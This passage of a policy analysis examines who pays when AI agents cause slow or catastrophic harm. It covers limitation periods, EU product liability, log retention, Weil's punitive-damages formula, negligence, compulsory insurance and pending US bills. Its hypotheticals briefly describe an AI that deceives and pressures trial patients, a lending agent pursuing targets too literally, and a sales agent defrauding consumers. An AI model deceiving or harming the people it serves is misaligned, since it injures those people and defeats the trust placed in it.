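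A court may treat each repetition of a wrong as a new wrong with its own deadline. The California Supreme Court did so in *Aryeh v. Canon* (2013), where a copier customer complained of improper charges that had begun years earlier. If a lender took an improper $100 fee every year for five years, a customer who sued at the end of year five under a four-year deadline could recover $400 even without the discovery rule. This doesn't help the claimant in the running example, because the firm took all its fees in year one.

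California has no general repose period for consumer, contract or product claims, so a court willing to excuse the delay could still hear a case about a loan from 15 years ago. Other states have final cut-offs, such as the ten-year period in *CTS v. Waldburger*. The deadline also depends on the type of transaction. If the agent had sold the customer securities instead of a loan, a federal fraud claim would expire two years after discovery or five years after the violation, whichever came first.

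Dissolving the firm creates another deadline. Customers can sue the shareholders of a dissolved California corporation for assets those shareholders received when it was wound up, but only until four years after the dissolution or until the claim expires, whichever comes first. If the lender dissolved at the end of year two and distributed its last $8 million, customers who sued in year five could try to recover that money. This rule would not let them recover the $10 million that the owners took out in year one.

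### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* treats software as a product and holds its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

Directives take effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws and twelve other countries had drafts. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, claimants generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

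A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops software, sells it under its own name or builds it for its own use. A model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. Each liable company can owe the full compensation, and no contract can limit what it owes the injured person. If California had these rules and they covered financial loss, the borrower would have a strong case against the developer.

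The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) entitles people to compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Puts a customer into an overpriced loan | No |
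| Sends someone's savings to the wrong account | No |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes, including income lost through the illness |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this gap with JPMorgan Chase's 13 October warning that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. The directive leaves other claims under national law intact, and these vary by country. French law has no general bar on negligence claims for financial loss, while German law is much more restrictive.

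For the losses it covers, the directive is fairly generous to claimants who discover harm late. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. In California, by contrast, not knowing the defendant's name does not normally stop the limitation period from running.

Claims end ten years after the product was placed on the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear, so much of that period may pass before any harm occurs. If the median lag between harm and discovery is five years and the chance of discovery is constant over time, ten years covers 75% of eventual discoveries when the harm happens on the day of release. When the harm happens six years after release, the remaining four years cover 43%. A substantial modification starts a new period, so frequent large updates could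 extend the time for claims about the updated version.

The directive also helps claimants with evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" proving it because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut either presumption. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Swedish and Finnish drafts leave out the word "excessive", which would make the second presumption easier to use.

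A firm that has already deleted its logs might escape the first presumption, because the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". In countries that allow the defence, the firm could also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. That defence could matter a good deal for AI models whose makers do not fully understand them.

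A separate proposal, the AI liability directive, might have helped people with financial losses. It would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims under national law, including claims for financial loss where that law allowed them. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament is split over bringing it back.

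### How long the records last

Yao regards the log of what the user and the agent did as the main evidence in cases about agents. A log can show what the owners authorised and when the agent departed from it. Few laws require firms to keep such logs, and those that do often let firms delete the logs long before the time to sue runs out.

The table compares several retention rules with related legal deadlines. The last column shows the share of eventual discoveries that would come before the required period ends, again assuming a five-year median lag.

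| Records | Minimum time to keep them | Time to bring a related claim | Discovered before the minimum ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act | Six months | Up to ten years for most product claims | 7% |
| US consumer credit applications | 25 months | Five years for lending discrimination | 25% |
| US brokers' records of customer orders | Three years | Up to five years for securities fraud | 34% |
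| California employers' data from automated hiring tools | Four years | Three years to complain to the state agency | 43% |

Only the California hiring rule requires firms to keep data for longer than the period people have to complain. The American credit and brokerage rules predate AI agents. They require firms to keep applications, the information used to judge them and customers' orders, but a firm could comply and still delete most of the record of what an agent did between receiving an instruction and acting on it.

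The AI Act comes closer to what a claimant needs because it requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, and they would not cover every lending agent. A system that assesses a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but one that only chooses among loans for an approved borrower may not. Developers must keep technical documentation for ten years. This could help show how a model worked, but not what it did for a particular customer. Privacy law also pushes firms to delete personal data they no longer need.

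American banking regulators have not filled the gap. According to Better Markets, their revised model-risk guidance, published in April 2026, leaves out agentic AI. The developer may not have the logs either, because Anthropic's terms require the company to destroy a customer's inputs and outputs promptly on request, except for backups and anything it must keep by law.

Once a firm expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant evidence, even evidence it would routinely delete. If it deletes electronic records anyway, an American federal court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the firm, but only if the firm meant to deprive the other side of them. The lender could therefore routinely delete its logs in year two, before any customer had complained, and normally face no penalty when the claims arrived in year five.

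## Strict liability and compulsory insurance for frontier developers

The customer in California may lose her case because she cannot prove carelessness five years later, because she lost only money, or because the lender has no money left. Legal scholars and lawmakers have proposed rules that would remove some of these obstacles. Most would apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most powerful AI models. Supporters mainly have disasters in mind, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid, but the rules could also help the customer because a large developer is much more likely than a small lender to have money in year five.

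### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Touro University law professor Weil proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, with extra damages when an accident could have gone much worse. He starts from the judgment-proof problem, where a developer could cause more harm than it could ever be made to pay for. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer. As he points out in Noema, a company in that position has no financial reason to care how much more harm it causes.

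His solution is to charge the developer for the risk of a disaster before one happens. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he explains that a jury would start from a smaller harm that the developer can afford to pay for. It would then add punitive damages for the disaster that the developer had risked by training and releasing the same system. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one claimant's share:

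S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected cost of disasters too large to pay for, estimated from what the developer should have known when it released the system. CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss from all the smaller harms. EP is an elasticity that measures how far preventing this claimant's injury would also have reduced the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the claimant's risk of injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the smaller harms.

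In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial uses deception and pressure to recruit patients, some of whom fall ill. If releasing the system also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, N would be $1 billion at $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use. If the smaller harms totaled $200 million, a patient who lost $2 million would normally receive 1% of the punitive damages, or $10 million. If her injury had an elasticity of 0.2 and the average was 0.5, she would receive $4 million.

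The elasticities are meant to stop developers from preventing only the small failures that lead to lawsuits. A developer that prevented those failures would pay less compensation, but its punitive damages would fall only if it also made a disaster less likely.

American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on a disaster that did not happen. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that legislators could require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could then train or release a model only after persuading an insurer to cover it.

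### When the warning is rare or late

The formula depends on smaller harms coming first. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that any smaller harm will happen, and that it would cost $200 million. The expected total, CT, is then $20 million, so the formula sets punitive damages at $10 billion if the harm happens. If the chance is 1%, the punitive damages are $100 billion. Weil says the largest liability policies currently cover around $10 billion, so an award on that scale could itself bankrupt the developer.

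He also suggests estimating CT more simply, by adding up the harm the system has done by the time its developer withdraws it. This would keep the punitive damages at $1 billion. But a developer with a 10% chance of ever paying them would expect to pay $100 million for a $1 billion risk. In replies to readers of his summary, Weil accepts that the framework would not work very well if developers expected few warnings.

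An unnoticed warning has much the same effect as no warning. Suppose a law based on Weil's proposal made the developer strictly liable for the lending customers' $30 million in losses, with N still at $1 billion and CT at $200 million. Those losses are 15% of CT, so the punitive damages would normally be 15% of N, or $150 million.

The award would depend heavily on how the jury described the flaw. If the developer should have trained the model not to pursue targets too literally, the same training might have reduced the risk of a disaster, and the full $150 million could be justified. If a simple check of each customer's income would have prevented the bad loans, the elasticity might be a tenth of the average, which would reduce the award to $15 million.

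| | Larger punitive award | Smaller punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $30 million | $30 million |
| Punitive damages | $150 million | $15 million |
| Total | $180 million | $45 million |
| Expected present cost, with a 50% chance of discovery in year five | $55 million | $14 million |

Late and uncertain discovery removes about 70% of the intended deterrent in both cases. Weil's formula adjusts for harms too large to pay for, but not for harms that people discover late or never. A court could correct for this by adding interest and applying the damages multiplier. That would be a smaller legal change than the one Weil wants, because courts already use punitive damages to make up for harms that never lead to a successful lawsuit.

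A long delay would also make N harder to estimate. A jury in year five would have to decide what risk a reasonable developer would have seen in year one, perhaps for a model that nobody can test any more. Weil is not very worried about inaccurate juries, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. But jurors who know how an AI system failed may consistently overestimate how obvious the risk was.

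Strict liability may not cover the harm from the loans. Weil wants courts to extend to AI the doctrine for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which create a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally applied this doctrine to users of dangerous things rather than sellers. The lending firm's customers lost only money, so they would probably need a new statute to claim under strict liability.

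### The case for negligence

Responding to Weil, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits frontier AI better than strict liability. His main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, even though other people receive much of the benefit.

Suppose a model that answers questions about medicine doses brings its users $100 million in benefits, causes $10 million in harm, and earns its developer $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer loses $5 million by letting the model answer, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer can let the model answer as long as it takes reasonable care.

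Weil replies that governments should subsidise the beneficial uses. Ramakrishnan thinks a general subsidy would fail, because the developer could accept the money and still train its model to refuse. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answers would change that, and it would be very hard to run. His objection applies less to a lending agent, since its owners charge for much of the good it does.

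The two also disagree about failures that nobody could have predicted. In a manuscript from July 2026, Weil argues that negligence cannot deal with them, because the developer skipped no reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies, as he does about activity levels, that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. He found no case of a developer claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions, and a customer who sues in year five may struggle to disprove that.

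She would also have to show that better precautions would have prevented her loss, which Weil considers a serious obstacle. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement, though his examples all involve physical injury. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a patient had received an overdose, and a federal appeals court said that a jury could infer the cause when carelessness had raised the risk of exactly the kind of harm that followed.

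For purely financial harm, Ramakrishnan admits existing negligence law leaves a gap. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a consumer, the consumer may have no claim against anyone. He proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This could cover a lending agent that lied about interest rates, but not one that honestly recommended an expensive loan. To cover the second case, he suggests, courts could also borrow from the duties of loyalty that advisers owe their clients.

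### Insolvency and the failure to look

Ramakrishnan also favors negligence because it gives a developer facing possible bankruptcy more reason to add precautions than strict liability does. Weil's proposed punitive damages and compulsory insurance address the same problem by charging developers for the full risk before any disaster.

Ramakrishnan also warns that a company expecting a ruinous judgment may gamble. Suppose the lending firm finds the flaw in year two and expects to owe $30 million in year five, when it will have $8 million. It stakes the $8 million on a bet with a 20% chance of returning $40 million and an 80% chance of returning nothing. The bet breaks even on average, but the customers bear most of the risk. If the firm doesn't bet, the customers collect $8 million and the owners get nothing. Betting gives the owners a 20% chance of keeping $10 million and lowers the customers'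 average recovery to $6 million.

The longer a company waits for a judgment, the more time it has to make risky bets. Ramakrishnan thinks any form of liability creates some temptation to make them, but that a negligence rule may weaken it because a court could count reckless behaviour against the company.

He also suggests that legislators consider extra damages against a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm it caused. This would penalize the delay itself. Like the damages multiplier, it could make staying silent cost a firm as much as telling customers at once, but only if the firm could pay the damages.

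Developers could also owe extra damages for not hiring independent investigators. After certain catastrophes, their officers and directors could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that such reforms would be enough, and concludes that regulation must require frontier developers to investigate risks before any harm occurs.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the idea that liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. In his AXRP interview, Weil argues that even the leading developers do not know how to make their systems safe, so the government cannot simply prescribe the right steps. Liability leaves the developer to find them. This argument is weaker for slow financial harm, where several useful steps are already known, such as keeping logs and auditing loans.

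### The nuclear model

American nuclear law deals differently with losses larger than a company can pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large reactor to carry private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to more than $16 billion. Liability normally stops there, though Congress can provide more.

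*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts this system to frontier AI. Developers would face strict, exclusive and capped liability for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or could easily have done so. Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only against the developer, which avoids lawsuits among the companies involved and lets insurers concentrate their money in one place.

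Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a legal cap on liability favors them less than it may seem to. If a developer has $5 billion, victims of a $200 billion disaster can collect at most $5 billion. With a legal cap of $50 billion and compulsory insurance up to that amount, they could collect ten times as much. Trout thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful.

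Compulsory insurance could also restrain the most optimistic developers. Suppose three developers are considering releasing similar models, each with a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and each would earn $50 million from the release. They estimate the chance at 0.2%, 1% and 3%. Only the first goes ahead, because it puts the expected cost of an accident at $20 million, which is less than it would earn. The true expected cost is $100 million. An insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least that much, so the first developer would stop too.

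Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done. The nuclear industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the government regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

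The nuclear system deals with delay more directly than most of the AI proposals, because radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure. After a serious accident, victims have at least three years from when they discover their injury and its cause. Congress removed an earlier 20-year cut-off in 1988. Operators also make their shared contributions after an accident, so they don't have to set aside billions of dollars in advance. Trout does not set a similar time limit for AI. A compulsory policy that paid only for claims made during its term could leave victims without cover if their harm surfaced later.

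Shared payment depends on which firms are still in business when damages are due. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar scheme in which frontier AI firms would jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay. Each firm's share would reflect its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. If $150 billion remained unpaid, a firm with 10% of the industry's risk would owe $15 billion. For slow harms, such a scheme must specify whether shares are based on the year of the harmful act or the year of discovery. Using the year of discovery would make new firms pay for harm done before they existed, while using the year of the act would mean that some of the firms that owe money may have closed.

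The nuclear model would not cover the lending firm's customers, because their $30 million loss is not a catastrophe. If the model were extended to ordinary losses, with only the developer liable, the lender could keep its $10 million in fees and owe its customers nothing. The developer would then have to monitor how every lender used its AI, even though the lenders choose the targets and keep the loan files.

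### Nuclear insurers or cyber insurers

Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more specific about when insurers reduce harm. Trout first asks why companies without insurance take too little care (they could go bankrupt, for example, or are racing competitors), then whether an insurer would be able and willing to correct this. He finds that insurers have the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that affect outsiders. They have less to add when risks are small or when a product harms its buyers, because the market already punishes careless sellers.

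If its customers notice nothing for five years, the lending firm faces no market penalty in that time. Late discovery therefore leaves more for an insurer to correct than Trout's general rule suggests. But it also means the insurer lacks the claims it would need to identify a careless lender.

Trout recommends requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic risks. Ideally they would insure through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The rule would bar pure captives, insurers that a single company owns to insure itself. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain if governments made AI insurance compulsory. He discloses the job in the paper and says the company did not fund the research.

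In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw a much less hopeful lesson from cyber insurance. They argue that neither lawsuits nor insurance has done much to improve companies' security. Cyber insurers have had little reliable data on which precautions work, and attackers keep changing their methods. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may also lose customers to one that only requires a form.

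Liability can make it harder to learn from a cyberattack. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods report that lawyers often run the investigation after a breach so that its findings stay confidential. Some tell investigators not to put their conclusions or recommendations in writing, in case claimants obtain them. A lender's lawyers could do the same with an audit of its AI agent, and customers would then discover their losses later or not at all.

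Both lessons could be right, because the nuclear and cyber insurance markets differ. A few developers with compulsory cover from one specialised insurer would resemble nuclear operators. They could not easily find a less demanding insurer, and one detailed inspection could prevent an enormous loss. Thousands of lenders buying small policies from competing insurers would be more like cyber insurance customers. Slow financial harm would be even harder to insure well than ransomware, because ransomware victims usually learn of the attack within days.

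### Companies for AI agents

Other proposals would give each agent assets from which claims could be paid. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a company that people own and an AI system runs. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Registering these companies would help late claimants identify who had acted, which can be hard because AI systems can copy themselves, merge or disappear.

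Registration does not keep money in the agent's company, though. If the owners can withdraw profits every year, the company could be empty by year five, like any other. Separate companies could also leave victims with less. Suppose the lending firm runs 50 copies of its agent and has $8 million. If one copy causes a $3 million loss, the firm can pay it in full. If each copy has its own company with an equal share of the money, customers can collect at most $160,000. New York's taxi owners split their fleets among companies to limit what victims could collect, and copying an agent costs much less than buying a taxi.

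For harms that surface after a median of five years, the company would have to keep its profits for about seven years, or buy insurance that continued after the company closed. The owners could also remain liable for whatever they had withdrawn. These rules would work equally well for an ordinary lender, so the main advantage of a separate company is that it identifies the agent. The company would have to stay on the register, and its logs would have to be kept, for as long as customers could sue.

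### Bills in December 2026

American bills differ widely in the losses and time limits they cover. The table compares two proposals with the existing nuclear law.

| Proposal or law | Who is liable | For what loss | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and in some cases the deployer | Physical, financial, reputational and serious emotional harm, and damage to other property | Four years after the claimant discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause |
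| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developers | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Six years from discovery of the injury |
| Price-Anderson Act | In practice, the reactor operator and its insurers | Injury and damage from a nuclear accident | At least three years from discovery, after a serious accident |

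The AI LEAD Act fits the lending case best. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The bill would make developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous systems (U.S. Senate, *AI LEAD Act*). In some cases, a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened.

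A customer who discovered both her loss and its cause in year five could sue until year nine. The bill sets no final cut-off, so if she discovered them in year 15, she could sue until year 19. The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, which could help a lender whose contract caps its claim at 12 months of fees.

The lender could escape a claim under the bill if it had used the agent as the developer intended, though customers could still sue it under state law. The bill makes a deployer liable if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it, and a deployer may also have to pay in place of a developer that is insolvent or out of the court's reach. In the lending case, the deployer is the one that has run out of money. To collect from the developer, customers would have to prove a defect, carelessness or a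 broken promise about the product, and the bill does not require anyone to keep logs that might provide the proof.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposes a model bill that would remove the need to prove a defect, but only after a catastrophe. The bill would exempt deployers entirely. Its $1 billion threshold for property damage applies to a single event or any 12-month period, so it could exclude even very large slow harms. Property damage of $400 million a year for three years would total $1.2 billion without meeting the threshold, even if a single flaw caused it all. The customers' losses on the loans would probably not count at any scale, because they were financial and involved no property damage.

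For models whose weights anyone can download, the bill limits strict liability to harm that occurs within five years of release. If a downloaded model caused a catastrophe in year six, victims would have to rely on existing law, however quickly they discovered the cause.

States have considered strict liability too. Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025, would have made developers of covered AI models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. The lender's customers might have qualified, because the lender was using the model rather than them, but they would have had to persuade a court that a purely financial loss was an injury. The bill did not pass that year.

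The newest federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in early December. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That could cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers, but it is less clear whether it would cover the lending agent, which pursued the target its owners had given it. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

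Senator Marsha Blackburn released another discussion draft in March, the Trump America AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains that, two years after enactment, the bill would repeal Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The bill aims to create a single federal rulebook, but it might leave in place many state consumer protection laws, which are among the laws a borrower would be most likely to use.

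The Trump administration also wants a national standard. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. This restriction would most clearly threaten strict liability for misuse. A borrower suing the developer of a lender's AI agent could argue that the restriction did not affect her claim, because the lender had used the agent for ordinary, lawful business.
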